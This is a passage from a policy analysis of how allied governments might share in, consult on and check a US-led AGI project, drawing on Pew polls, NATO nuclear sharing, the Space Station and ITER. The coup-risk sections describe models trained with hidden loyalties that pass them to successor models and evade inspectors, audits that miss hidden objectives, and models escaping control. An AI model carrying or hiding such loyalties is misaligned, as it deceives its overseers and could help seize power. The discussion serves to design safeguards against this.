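Belfield's definition depends partly on what people accept, and polls give some idea of that. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the latest survey of the founding countries on AI. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between January and April 2025, and surveyed Americans separately. Neither survey covered New Zealand. The table shows how many people in the other founding countries had "a lot" or "some" trust in each government to regulate AI effectively.

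| Country | Trust the US | Don't trust the US | Trust their own country |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 58% | 26% | 55% |
| Japan | 41% | 32% | 41% |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 48% | 57% |
| Netherlands | 35% | 56% | 68% |
| Canada | 33% | 56% | 64% |
| Germany | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| Australia | 30% | 67% | 65% |
| United States | 44% | 47% | 44% |

On average, weighted by population, about 39% of people in the seven allied countries trusted the United States. In five of the countries, people trusted their own government more than the United States by at least 20 points, which supports Belfield's case for including those governments. In Japan and South Korea, the two founders closest to China, there was no such gap.

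These people were answering a question about regulation, which most of them probably took to mean rules for chatbots, not control of a system that could replace most workers. The survey is also more than a year old, and views of the United States have since worsened. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. The share of Canadians who called the United States a reliable partner had fallen from 83% in 2022 to 35%. In eight European countries, the share fell by 28 to 52 points, according to the Pew Research Center. A new poll on AI would probably find less trust than the table shows, at least in Canada and Europe.

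In the same round of polling, 46% of Americans said that their government considers other countries' interests in foreign policy, according to Pew Research Center's *Comparing how Americans and others around the world view the United States*. Across the 36 other countries, a median of 32% said it considers the interests of countries like theirs. In the Netherlands, a proposed founder, about one in ten said so.

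Adding allies might not make the project more acceptable to everyone else. The 2025 survey found that a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports on a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 other countries, mostly middle-income ones, in early 2026. There the medians were 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. The two surveys covered different countries, so they don't show a change over time, but they do suggest that a project with German and Dutch partners would look better than one run by the US alone to people in rich countries, and perhaps no better to people in Pakistan or Peru.

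### Objections to giving more people a say

One reply is that governments can consent for their citizens. Parliaments approve defence treaties without holding referendums, and voters who dislike the result can elect someone else. This works reasonably well for countries in the project, but it doesn't cover people in other countries. Even members' consent would mean less if their only alternative were to have no say in AGI. A treaty signed by one government could also lose its support after the next election. In 2025, 53% of Australians on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left, and in Canada the figures were 47% and 21%. It would therefore be wise to get the opposition's agreement early.

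Another reply is that good outcomes matter more than procedure. If the project built safe AGI and cured diseases everywhere, few people would care who had voted. Goodin leaves room for this view, since his principles cover only matters that people ought to settle by voting and don't determine which matters those are. The reply is convincing in emergencies, since nobody should have to wait for a vote before shutting down a model that is escaping control.

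This argument is much less convincing for slower decisions, such as what values to train into a model, because people disagree about which outcomes are good. Outsiders without a vote would also depend on the members' continuing goodwill. Forethought wants to give outsiders benefits partly so that they don't steal the weights or race to build their own AGI. Once the members were too far ahead to fear either, they would lose that reason to be generous.

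The practical objection is that a wider body would be unworkable or would empower autocracies. If votes followed world population, India and China would together have a little over a third, enough to block any decision that needed two-thirds. The United States would have 4%, which no president would accept. But *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* describes the all-affected principle as a claim about who is entitled to inclusion, not a plan for organising government. The principle also gives a say to people rather than governments, so a seat for a dictator satisfies it poorly. A designer could accept that a world parliament for AGI is impossible and still give outsiders a hearing, some votes on a short list of decisions, or protections that members can't vote away.

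### A test for a draft arrangement

Few people have a claim on everything an AGI project does. German voters, for example, have no obvious interest in where an American data centre gets its water. So it is better to check a draft one decision at a time, using these questions.

1. Whom would this decision bind, and whom would it affect deeply and almost certainly?
2. If those people objected, what could their representatives do? They might vote, block the decision, delay it or leave the project at a bearable cost.
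3. Would that still work if the US government badly wanted the decision to go ahead?

If a group has nothing under the second question, or only something that fails the third, the designer should give it more or deny the project the power to make the decision.

Under Intelsat for AGI, releasing a model that can do most office work would need a two-thirds vote. The release would deeply affect office workers in both Leeds and Manila. Britain would have a vote, but the Philippines would not unless it bought equity, even though it has a defence treaty with the United States and was the only country in Pew's 2026 survey on AI regulation where people trusted Washington more than both Beijing and Brussels.

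A modest fix would be to attach votes on major decisions to the tenth of equity set aside for countries in good standing. Those countries would choose the delegates who cast the votes. Even if governments bought every remaining share, the founders would together have 67%, just enough for two-thirds if they all agreed. If Britain or Japan objected, the other founders would need support from outside the founding group.

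## Allies as a check on power inside the United States

An allied share in an AGI project might protect Americans as well as foreigners. A president, the head of an agency or a company's chief executive could use AGI to seize and keep power at home. Foreign governments with inspectors, votes or keys inside the project might make that harder.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Even dictators depend on other people to fight for them, run the government and keep the economy going. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains that if AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers, a would-be ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate.

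In a crisis, an army might hurriedly buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. The robots might then obey an illegal presidential order that human soldiers would have refused. The president wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

A model could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that someone has trained it to serve one person while appearing to serve an institution. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions, then tells them to build the next model with a hidden loyalty to him. That model builds its successor with the same loyalty. By the time the army tests one of these systems before buying it, several generations of disloyal models may have worked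 on helping it pass.

A few people could also keep the most capable models to themselves. They might use the models to hack the army's robots, or work within the political system, using them to tailor propaganda, find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents selectively.

All of this depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025. The most direct evidence concerns hidden loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that people can already train simple ones into openly available models, and that auditors who can only question those models may miss them. It also mentions a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this may not have been deliberate. These examples are still far from a model that could help stage a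 coup while deceiving well-equipped inspectors.

### Would several democracies be safer than one?

Forethought gives two reasons for thinking that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Each country would fear losing power to the others, so it would demand checks and balances when they set up the project. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

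Allies worry more about American power over them than about how power is divided inside the United States. A Canadian government that fears American domination might still tolerate a president who ignored Congress but honoured the treaty. Forethought's newsletter post on middle powers gives allies some reason to care about US democracy, since they would expect a democratic United States to be a more reliable friend. That is plausible over decades, but it gives a prime minister less reason to start a quarrel with Washington this year.

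The argument about the median leader depends on the voting rule. Suppose that one democratic leader in 20 would take dictatorial power if the chance arose, and that the leaders are independent of each other. With nine founding members, the median leader would do so only if at least five of them would, and the chance of that is about 1 in 30,000. But Forethought's own design gives the United States 52% of the votes, so the American president alone can settle ordinary decisions, and the chance that the deciding leader would take dictatorial power is still 1 in 20.

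Major decisions are better protected because, in Forethought's summary, they require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A president would therefore need the support of five of the eight allies. The draft treaty leaves this condition out, and without it he might reach two-thirds of the votes with the help of governments that bought in later. The allies would only have to go along with a dictatorship, even if they didn't want one. The table shows how quickly the protection weakens as each ally becomes more likely to give in.

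| Chance that each ally agrees to a dangerous change | Chance that at least five of eight agree |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 1 in 65,000 |
| 30% | About 6% |
| 50% | About 36% |

These figures assume that each ally decides independently. In practice, Washington could put pressure on all of them at once, and they might well give in together, so the 1 in 65,000 estimate is much too low.

Member countries could also become less democratic. Forethought cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The difference supports choosing democracies as members. But 31% is still a large minority, the founding treaty might last until 2045, and the draft has no procedure for suspending a founder that stops being a democracy.

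### The case for and against a single Western project

Several American companies now build frontier models, and each has the expertise to notice if another's models behave suspiciously. Merging the companies would concentrate power that allies would then have to check. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good for this reason, but stresses the uncertainty.

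The arguments for merging are much the same as those for a monopoly: less racing between Western companies, a longer lead over China and better security for the weights. Forethought has doubts about each. Regulation could slow a race between companies, and companies have commercial reasons to examine each other's systems. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the weights. A large enough project might have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined.

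Fewer outsiders would be able to expose wrongdoing in a single project, and no competitor would force it to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with the president. Its designers could include safeguards, but the project could drop them once it no longer needed customers or allies. *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that the leading project might be the only organisation with enough knowledge to find hidden loyalties in its own models, and that the AI it used for the search might have hidden loyalties too. Allied inspectors with weaker tools would also struggle to detect such loyalties. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the few people in control of a successful American superintelligence project would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, making a coup far more likely.

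Leaving AGI to companies is not obviously safer. By default, a company's AGI would answer to its chief executive or its board, and Forethought points out that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board or ignore it. If Washington is going to merge the companies anyway, allied oversight is better than none. But the 2024 note considers a merger plausible, not inevitable, and none had happened by the start of December 2026. Allies would be unwise to lobby for a merger just so they could help supervise the merged project.

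In one intermediate design, the project would do only the first and most expensive stage of training, plus safety tests. It would then have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Forethought also suggests requiring the leader to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If an allied developer could buy them, allied inspectors would have tools not far behind the models they were inspecting. As with Belfield's local copies, this would increase the risk of theft.

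### Why allies might fail as a check

Allied inspectors may not have enough access to detect hidden problems in a model. Anthropic tested this kind of inspection by having one team train a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking other teams, with different levels of access, to find it. The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which the auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and the training data, and the team that could only query the model failed. Most outside auditors can also only query the model, so an allied right to "test the model" could mean very little unless the agreement specified what access inspectors would get.

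Allies may also keep quiet about problems they find. Forethought's newsletter post advises middle powers to put their diplomatic and military weight behind American foreign policy, so that Washington has a reason to keep them strong and supplied with frontier AI. A government following this advice would be reluctant to publish an audit that embarrassed the president. The agreement could take that decision away from governments by requiring evaluators to send their findings at the same time to every member government and to congressional leaders of both parties.

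Allies could even help a president get around Congress. Control over spending is one of Congress's main checks on a president, and allied money would weaken it. *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar point about countries rich in oil or minerals, whose governments often become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes. Data centres abroad would also be harder for congressional committees to investigate. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring Congress's approval to spend allied contributions and by opening foreign sites to its investigators, and a president's objection to these terms would be a warning sign.

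### A hidden loyalty ordered by a president

Suppose a president secretly tells the project's director to train the models that will control military drones to put his orders above the law.

Allied evaluators would have the best chance of catching this if they could examine the weights, training data and code. They could also keep a digital fingerprint of the model they had approved (a short code calculated from its weights) and check that the army was using the same model. The president's obvious response would be to declare the military version too secret for foreigners. The evaluators would then know only that he had shut them out, but that would be worth telling Congress.

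Allied votes could stop the president from openly having a model trained for personal loyalty, but they would not detect a secret order to do so. In Forethought's design, the rules that a model is trained to follow are a major decision subject to a vote, and the suggested rules include a ban on loyalty to any one country or person. Allies could also vote against releasing any model that their evaluators hadn't inspected.

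Allied custody would be useful only after somebody raised the alarm. Allies could then use a kill switch on a data centre or refuse to unlock the weights. This might work if the model were still there, but it would be too late if drones already carried their own copies.

### A hidden loyalty planted by a company

The chief executive of the company building the models could also plant the loyalty, without the president's knowledge. He may not need a dramatic plan to gain power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally before or without releasing it, describes how a government could come to depend on a company's systems for critical operations and gradually lose power to whoever controlled them.

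If a company's AI models had a secret loyalty, the White House would be one of the victims, so it would have good reason to let allied evaluators inspect them. The evaluators would need to start early, with the models the company uses for its own research, because those could pass the loyalty on to later models. Inspecting only the finished product might miss it.

Allied votes could help prevent a plot by a company's engineers to plant a loyalty in the model. Choosing the contractor is a major decision in Forethought's design, so allies could insist on at least two companies that check each other's models. Split keys would help less. They might stop a company from running a finished model on its own, but its engineers would have to work with the unlocked model during training, which is when they would plant the loyalty.

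Allies matter less in this case than in the previous one. The American government could search the company's offices, arrest its executives or take it over, and would want to. The extra evaluators from allied countries would still be valuable, especially Britain's, who have a larger budget.

### A lawful decision to exclude allies

Finally, Congress could pass a law ending allied access to the project, the president could sign it, and the courts could uphold it. The June 2026 ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models restricted access in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

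If a US law excluded allies from the project, their evaluators would have nothing to detect, since the law would be public, and would soon have to leave. Allies could use their votes to object, but the American data centres and staff would still be under American law. Only custody could let allies disrupt the project in response, by withholding their parts of the key or shutting down the data centres on their territory.

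Allies could use their keys to resist a law that restricts their access, but it is less clear that they should. If the purpose of the allied share is to protect American democracy, such a law is a product of that democracy, and a key that can stop a usurper can also stop an elected Congress. A designer could separate the two cases by allowing allies to withhold their keys only when there is evidence of a hidden loyalty or a seizure of power, and by settling disputes about access with compensation, such as a refund of their investment. Allies who wanted the keys mainly as insurance against being excluded would give up a lot by accepting this, and they should say openly which purpose they care about.

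### Checks that need no ally

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a purely American project could police itself. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to block decisions. The staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before training it, using it internally or giving it access to more systems. An internal audit team would check how the project handled risks. Any technician could briefly halt a training run, and staff could dispute a decision through a representative who kept them anonymous.

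She would also strengthen whistleblower protections. Contractors already have some protection if they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger could be hard to prove when nobody knows how to measure the risk. One proposal she cites would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

These measures would do a lot to restrain a company but much less to restrain a president. Emergency reports, for instance, would go to the president as well as to the project's own teams, so they would alert him even if he were the one abusing power. If he could also dismiss the board and the auditors, little inside the project could stop him. Evaluators employed by other governments would at least not depend on him for their jobs.

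Congress and the courts have powers that no ally has, such as cutting off money, ordering officials to testify and removing a president from office. *AI-Enabled Coups* reflects this difference in recommending that legislative committees and courts, and "ideally" allied nations, oversee a centralised project. Allied evaluators would therefore be most useful for giving evidence to American institutions that can act on it.

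Domestic and allied safeguards can also conflict. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the data centres used for training from outside networks, which rules out shutting them down remotely. An ally that wanted a kill switch there would need someone on site.

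## Consultation without a vote: the NATO nuclear model

An ally that can't get a vote or a key might still get a promise that the United States will consult it before acting. NATO has relied on such a promise for its nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Its experience suggests how much consultation is worth to an ally and which parts of the arrangement would carry over to AGI.

### Bombs on allied bases, and a committee

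Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement, the United States stores some of its nuclear bombs at bases in Europe, and several allies volunteer aircraft and train crews that could drop them in a war. The United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs, according to NATO (2026). Only the American president can release them. The Financial Times, as quoted in a newsletter by walberque, counted six countries that host nuclear-capable aircraft.

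The Nuclear Planning Group is a committee where defence ministers from every NATO country except France, which chose to stay out, discuss nuclear doctrine, planning, exercises and the placing of forces. A country can belong without hosting a bomb or supplying an aircraft. When NATO had 28 members, 27 sat on the committee and 15 took part in nuclear sharing, according to the Oxford Research Group. People understandably confuse membership with nuclear sharing, because the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear weapons sharing 2023* (2023) counts cooperation on planning and targeting as a form of nuclear sharing.

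Neither arrangement gives an ally a vote on whether the United States uses its nuclear weapons. Under nuclear sharing, a government that opposed a strike could withhold its own contribution by ordering its pilots to stay on the ground, but it couldn't stop an American submarine from firing.

The allies have less power than NATO's own description suggests. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)* (2026) says that allies keep political control of "all aspects" of nuclear deterrence and that the committee decides by consensus. But the alliance owns no nuclear weapons, as Chatham House's *NATO nuclear policy* (2021) points out, and the United States, Britain and France each keep full control of their own. The Dutch minister can therefore block a NATO policy, but not an American launch. If a draft AGI agreement promises decisions "by consensus", readers should check whether the consensus covers the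 project's actions or only the committee's documents.

### How allies settled for a hearing

Congress ended wartime atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946. By the late 1950s Soviet missiles could reach American cities, and European governments doubted that a president would risk New York to save Paris. West Germans also feared that the Americans would be too willing to fight a nuclear war on German soil. At a meeting in Athens in 1962, the United States and Britain promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances permitted. The condition was reasonable, since missiles might arrive within half an hour, but it left Washington to judge when it applied.

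American officials also proposed a much more ambitious plan, the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles that the allies would own and pay for jointly, with sailors from several countries in each crew. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, rejected the idea in January 1963 because he didn't want to depend on the United States, according to Wikipedia's *NATO Nuclear Planning Group*. Britain thought the benefits would be too small to justify the extra cost, and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, doubted that the fleet would be effective. West German governments were nonetheless the plan's main European supporters, because they had few other ways to gain a say in nuclear matters.

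The fleet's weakness was that allies would have paid for the ships and crewed them, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing. An AGI project could repeat this mistake by selling allies shares in data centres while one government alone decided what ran there.

By the end of 1964 President Johnson had stopped pushing for the fleet. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted a committee instead, and NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Seven countries attended its first meeting, in Washington in April 1967. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other allies took turns in the remaining three for a year at a time. Keeping the group small made detailed discussion easier, and rotating the seats made the arrangement more bearable for the countries left out. The rotation ended in 1979, when the committee opened to all eligible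 members.

### What the allies gained

The best example of allied influence is a set of guidelines that NATO adopted in 1969 on how it might first use short-range nuclear weapons in a war. Britain and West Germany had no vote on American launches, but they moved the alliance's policy towards their own view, largely by writing the draft. They treated first use mainly as a limited warning to make the Soviet Union stop, while many American planners thought more in terms of winning the battle. NATO also agreed that year to give special weight to the views of the countries most directly affected, such as those on whose soil the weapons would explode. Neither the guidelines nor this agreement could bind an American president in a crisis.

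The limits of consultation became clear in October 1973, when the United States put its forces around the world, including those in Europe, on higher alert during the Arab-Israeli war. Most allies learned of it only afterwards. This didn't break the Athens promise, which covered the use of nuclear weapons, not alerts. But the alert could have made European bases a target, and the allies had no right to be consulted about it.

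Nuclear sharing also benefited the United States. The Oxford Research Group credits it with strengthening political ties, and reports an argument that it gave allies less reason to build their own bombs. It is hard to separate that effect from the effect of the American promise to defend them. If sharing contributed at all, the United States gained that restraint without giving up any control over its weapons.

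The committee is still active. The United States chairs its advisory body of senior officials, the High Level Group, which met in Brussels on 6 May 2026 to prepare for the ministers' June meeting (NATO, 2026). The group met again in Helsinki on 21 October (The Brussels Times, *NATO allies chart future of nuclear deterrence in Helsinki meeting*). Between those meetings, 17 countries were due to take part in NATO's annual nuclear exercise in Italy, without live weapons (The Brussels Times, *NATO launches nuclear deterrence drill as tensions rise globally*, 2026). Exercises teach allied officers things that a minister can't learn from a briefing, such as how quickly a request would reach Washington in practice.

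### A planning group for AGI

Classified briefings would be the simplest part to copy. American officials would regularly tell allied ministers and their experts what the newest models could do, which safety tests they had failed and whether anyone had tried to steal the weights. Ministers would need a permanent staff, as they have at NATO, because few defence ministers could question a safety test unaided. The agreement should also let allied experts ask for further tests, because otherwise they would see only the results Washington chose to show them.

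The group could then write guidelines for military use. These might set out which targets an AI system may attack, when a person must approve the attack, and what to do if the system behaves unexpectedly. The 1969 rule would adapt well, giving special weight to Norway's views if an American cyber operation ran from a data centre there, or to Japan's if it crossed Japanese networks. Allies should offer to write the first drafts, as Britain and West Germany did. Britain's testing institute could draft the parts on safety.

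Allies would also want notice before the project trained or released a major model. Washington could start by notifying them during the 30-day government review in the June 2026 executive order.

| Day | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | The company gives Washington the model, and Washington tells the allies |
| 10 | American testers brief allied experts, who can ask for more tests |
| 20 | Allied governments send written objections |
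| 25 | Washington answers each objection in writing |
| 30 | Washington and the company decide whether to release the model |

The allies would have ten days to prepare an objection based on a briefing, which is tight for a government but possible. If American testers needed 20 days to produce their first results, the allies would have no time. They would therefore need either a longer period or a rule that the period starts only when their experts receive the results. The order is also voluntary, so a company could skip the process.

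Notice to allies should cover decisions to withdraw a model as well as to release one. Allied hospitals and armies may come to depend on American AI, and losing it suddenly could hurt them more than a release they opposed.

Finally, an ally could insist that any data centre on its territory have its consent. Host governments have used this power over nuclear weapons. In 1959 de Gaulle refused to let the United States store them in France unless France controlled them, and the Americans moved about 200 aircraft to bases in Britain and West Germany. His refusal kept the bombs out of France but gave him no say over them. A large data centre needs a power supply and takes years to build, so it would be much harder to move than a squadron, and a host's refusal would have more effect once the building was running. The time to set conditions is before construction, when a host might require that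 it be told what kinds of model the site trains, that its own inspectors can enter, and that any new military use have its fresh consent.

Host consent is stronger than consultation because the host can block an action. An ally with no data centres would have only the briefings, guidelines and notice.

### Where the analogy breaks

NATO's promise to consult on nuclear use covers one rare decision, and everyone would know if a president had made it. An AGI system would work continuously on thousands of tasks, too many for governments to discuss each one beforehand. Allies also might not find out if an American agency broke the guidelines for using AI, since a cyberattack can stay hidden for months. The guidelines would therefore need to be backed by records of how agencies had used the models, checked by someone outside those agencies.

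Models also change much faster than warheads. Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026, promised the EU access to Mythos 5 in June, and had version 5.1 by September. A briefing on Mythos 5 at the ministers' June meeting would have been out of date by autumn.

Frequent small updates could also add up to a large change without triggering a rule about "major" releases. Suppose Washington had to give notice of any update that raised a model's score on an agreed test by at least 20%. If weekly updates each raised the score by 3%, none would trigger the rule, but after seven weeks the score would be about 23% higher (1.03⁷ ≈ 1.23). The rule should apply to the total change since the last consultation.

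The larger difference is who decides. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that an American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, while the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release AI models. She adds that the harm from a release comes later, when other people misuse the model. A president's promise to consult allies would therefore do little unless it also bound the companies, although this gap may narrow now that the government has begun to intervene in releases.

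In one respect, consultation suits AI better than nuclear weapons. The Athens promise needed its escape clause because a nuclear war might leave only minutes for a decision. Companies plan training runs and releases months ahead, so Washington would rarely have a good reason to skip consultation. An AI agreement could limit the emergency exception to cases such as a theft of model weights or a model escaping control, and require Washington to explain its use in writing within, say, three days.

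### What NATO did about AI in 2026

NATO had a chance to try something like this in 2026 and mostly avoided it. Anthropic first gave Mythos, which could find and exploit security flaws in almost any system, to a small group of mainly American organisations. None was based in the EU, according to Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. Britain was among the few countries that could test it early. Germany had been asking for access since the announcement, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *Anthropic e l'AI al centro del vertice NATO* (2026).

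OpenAI came closer to a capability briefing in April, when it told American agencies and the Five Eyes allies what its new cyber model could do, as Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported. But a company briefing a potential customer can choose what to reveal, and can't promise how the American government will use the model.

The June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's most capable cyber models led to a worldwide shutdown that lasted 18 days, until 30 June, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, which draws on reporting by Politico. The Commerce Department lifted the ban but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Omran Sharaf, an official from the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" so that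 they could apply similar standards, instead of having controls imposed on them. He was asking for consultation, which Washington presumably did not already offer.

NATO leaders met in Ankara a week later, on 7 and 8 July. An official had told Politico that AI would get only a brief mention in their closing statement. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, expected allies to discuss it on the sidelines, because they avoid formal discussion of subjects they don't already agree on. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, the leaders committed to "adopting powerful AI models" and to building a shared computing cloud for warfare. They made no commitment on who would get the models or whether Washington would consult anyone before cutting off access.

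The European allies may have preferred it that way. Their unspoken aim was to avoid a public argument with the United States, according to *NATO After Ankara* (2026), an assessment from the Estonian think tank ICDS. The silence counted as a success for the summit, but it left the dispute over access unresolved.

Access has improved since. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic promised it, but still had no access to version 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). In November OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's communications agency its cyber defence models. OpenAI said NATO was using up to 300 billion tokens (small chunks of text) a month, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity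 AI* (2026) reports that NATO operators also built and deployed AI agents in an exercise that month with the company's help.

These deals make NATO a large customer. Dylan Browne, the agency's head, said that data on its usage would help it compare rival products and decide what to buy. That might get NATO a better price, but it wouldn't entitle an ally to advance notice of a new export ban. Heavier use would also make the next ban more disruptive.

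An AGI planning group would also fit awkwardly within NATO. Of the eight allies that Forethought would make founding members, only Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands belong to NATO, so Japan and South Korea would be excluded. A separate group, small at first and with some rotating seats, would suit the likely members better.

### When consultation becomes a formality

Outsiders can't easily tell whether nuclear consultation still changes anything. After the June 2026 meeting, NATO (2026) published a single paragraph in which the ministers reaffirmed their commitment to deterrence and agreed to modernise their capabilities. The secrecy is understandable, but the public would see much the same paragraph whether the ministers had argued for hours or listened to an American presentation.

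An AGI group could keep a classified log of each decision that required consultation, and let auditors or parliamentary committees from the member states read it. They should look for these signs:

- Allied ministers learn of decisions at the same time as journalists, or receive the documents too late for their experts to read them.
- Washington uses the emergency exception for decisions it had planned for weeks.
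- American officials write every draft, and the final text never differs from it.
- Members drop difficult subjects from the agenda because they disagree, as happened with AI access at Ankara.
- Allied experts raise objections in private that their ministers never repeat, because they fear losing access to the models.

Suppose the log shows 12 decisions in a year. Washington gave full notice of nine and claimed an emergency for the other three. The allies objected to four of the nine, and Washington changed one. That would be a respectable record for a group without votes, although the auditors should check the three emergencies. If Washington had changed none, it might have ignored the allies, or it might have dealt with their concerns before writing the draft. A second year with objections and no changes would make it much more likely that Washington was ignoring them.

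If the log had no objections, the allies might be satisfied, or they might have concluded that objecting was useless. An auditor could find out which by asking the allied experts separately, without their ministers or the Americans present.

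## Rights in return for contributions: the Space Station, ITER and shared profits

An ally that pays for or builds part of a project can ask for a fixed share of what the project produces, in addition to being consulted. It keeps that share even when its partners overrule it. Governments have made such agreements for the International Space Station and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France.

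### The Space Station: hours for hardware

In January 1998, the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries agreed to build the Space Station together. The treaty's text is attached to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). NASA leads overall management and sets the safety rules. Each partner owns the parts it supplies, manages them and keeps legal authority over them. Partners earn the right to use the station by supplying places to work, such as laboratories, or things that keep the station running, such as power and robot arms.

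NASA signed separate memoranda with its partners to fix their shares. Under the *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) between NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), ESA keeps 51% of the laboratory it built, NASA gets 46.7% and Canada gets 2.3%. NASA and Canada receive their shares in return for the power and equipment they provide, and NASA's share also reflects its work in managing the station. Russia keeps everything it supplies, and the other four partners share a separate pool of power and crew time.

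| Partner | European laboratory | Pooled power and crew time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.7% | 76.6% |
| Japan | None | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Europe therefore has half a laboratory but only a twelfth of the shared power and astronaut time needed to use it. Russia gets three places in a crew of seven, and the other partners share the time that the remaining four astronauts have left after maintenance. If those four had 100 hours a week left for research, Europe would get 8.3 of them. Crew places are divided by the same percentages, so Europe is entitled to about a third of one place, or four months a year. Canada can send someone for six months about every five and a half years.

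Each of the four partners pays a share of the common running costs equal to its share of the pool. They try to avoid sending each other money. Europe, for example, covered the cost of launching its laboratory on the Space Shuttle by building parts of two connecting modules for NASA and supplying laboratory equipment. This kept the spending in European factories, which presumably made it easier to defend at home. A partner can also sell or swap its hours. If it fails to do its share of the work, the others can discuss reducing its allocation.

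A board with a member from each agency makes the main operating decisions by consensus. If the members can't agree in time, the NASA chair decides, but the chair can't change the partners' agreed shares. A partner that disputes a decision can refuse to carry it out on its own modules while consultations continue. The chair can't settle political disputes, which the governments have to negotiate. NASA takes over only if the crew is in danger and there is no time to agree.

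The treaty also lets each partner judge whether a proposed use of its own module is peaceful, but a partner can't use this power to cut off another's electricity. A similar rule would suit an ally that hosts a data centre and wants a say over its military use. The ally could refuse military work there but not disrupt civilian work elsewhere.

The partners kept their agreed shares, but NASA cut back the planned station. The memorandum expected a crew of seven once NASA had supplied a living module and a rescue vehicle. NASA cancelled both, and the station had no more than three long-term residents until 2009. Europe's 8.3% share of the pool began only when its laboratory was in place in February 2008, ten years after the agreement. An AGI partner would be safer with a minimum amount as well as a percentage, such as a set number of chips available to it from a set date.

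### ITER: a veto for 9%

ITER has seven members: the European Union (through its nuclear body, Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe, as host, pays 45% of the costs and the others 9% each, and they split any cost increases in the same proportions, according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*.

ITER's members mostly contribute components rather than cash. ITER gives each set of components a fixed value in its own unit of account, whatever the member's factories charge. A country with expensive factories therefore pays more for the same credit. This avoids arguments about exchange rates and padded invoices, but nobody is sure what the whole reactor costs.

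The ITER agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), gives small contributors much more power than they have on the Space Station. The members must agree unanimously on the total budget, the choice of director-general, changes to cost sharing and the admission of new members, so a country that pays 9% can block any of these. On most other matters the members seek consensus, and if that fails they vote, with votes weighted by contribution. Decisions on safety and licensing also need Europe's consent, because the reactor is on its territory.

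ITER's members share knowledge equally however much they contribute, so South Korea gets the same rights as Europe for a fifth of the contribution. A member that invents something while working on the project must license it free of charge to the others for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them commercial licences for fusion, on terms no worse than it gives anyone else. For trade secrets that a company already had, other members get only a promise of "best efforts" to license or supply them.

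A country that leaves ITER keeps the licences it has, but it still owes its share of the construction cost and, if the reactor is already running, its share of the dismantling cost. No member can give notice in the first ten years, and the host can't withdraw at all. If an AGI project copied these terms, the United States would probably be the host and so would have promised to stay.

### How ITER fared

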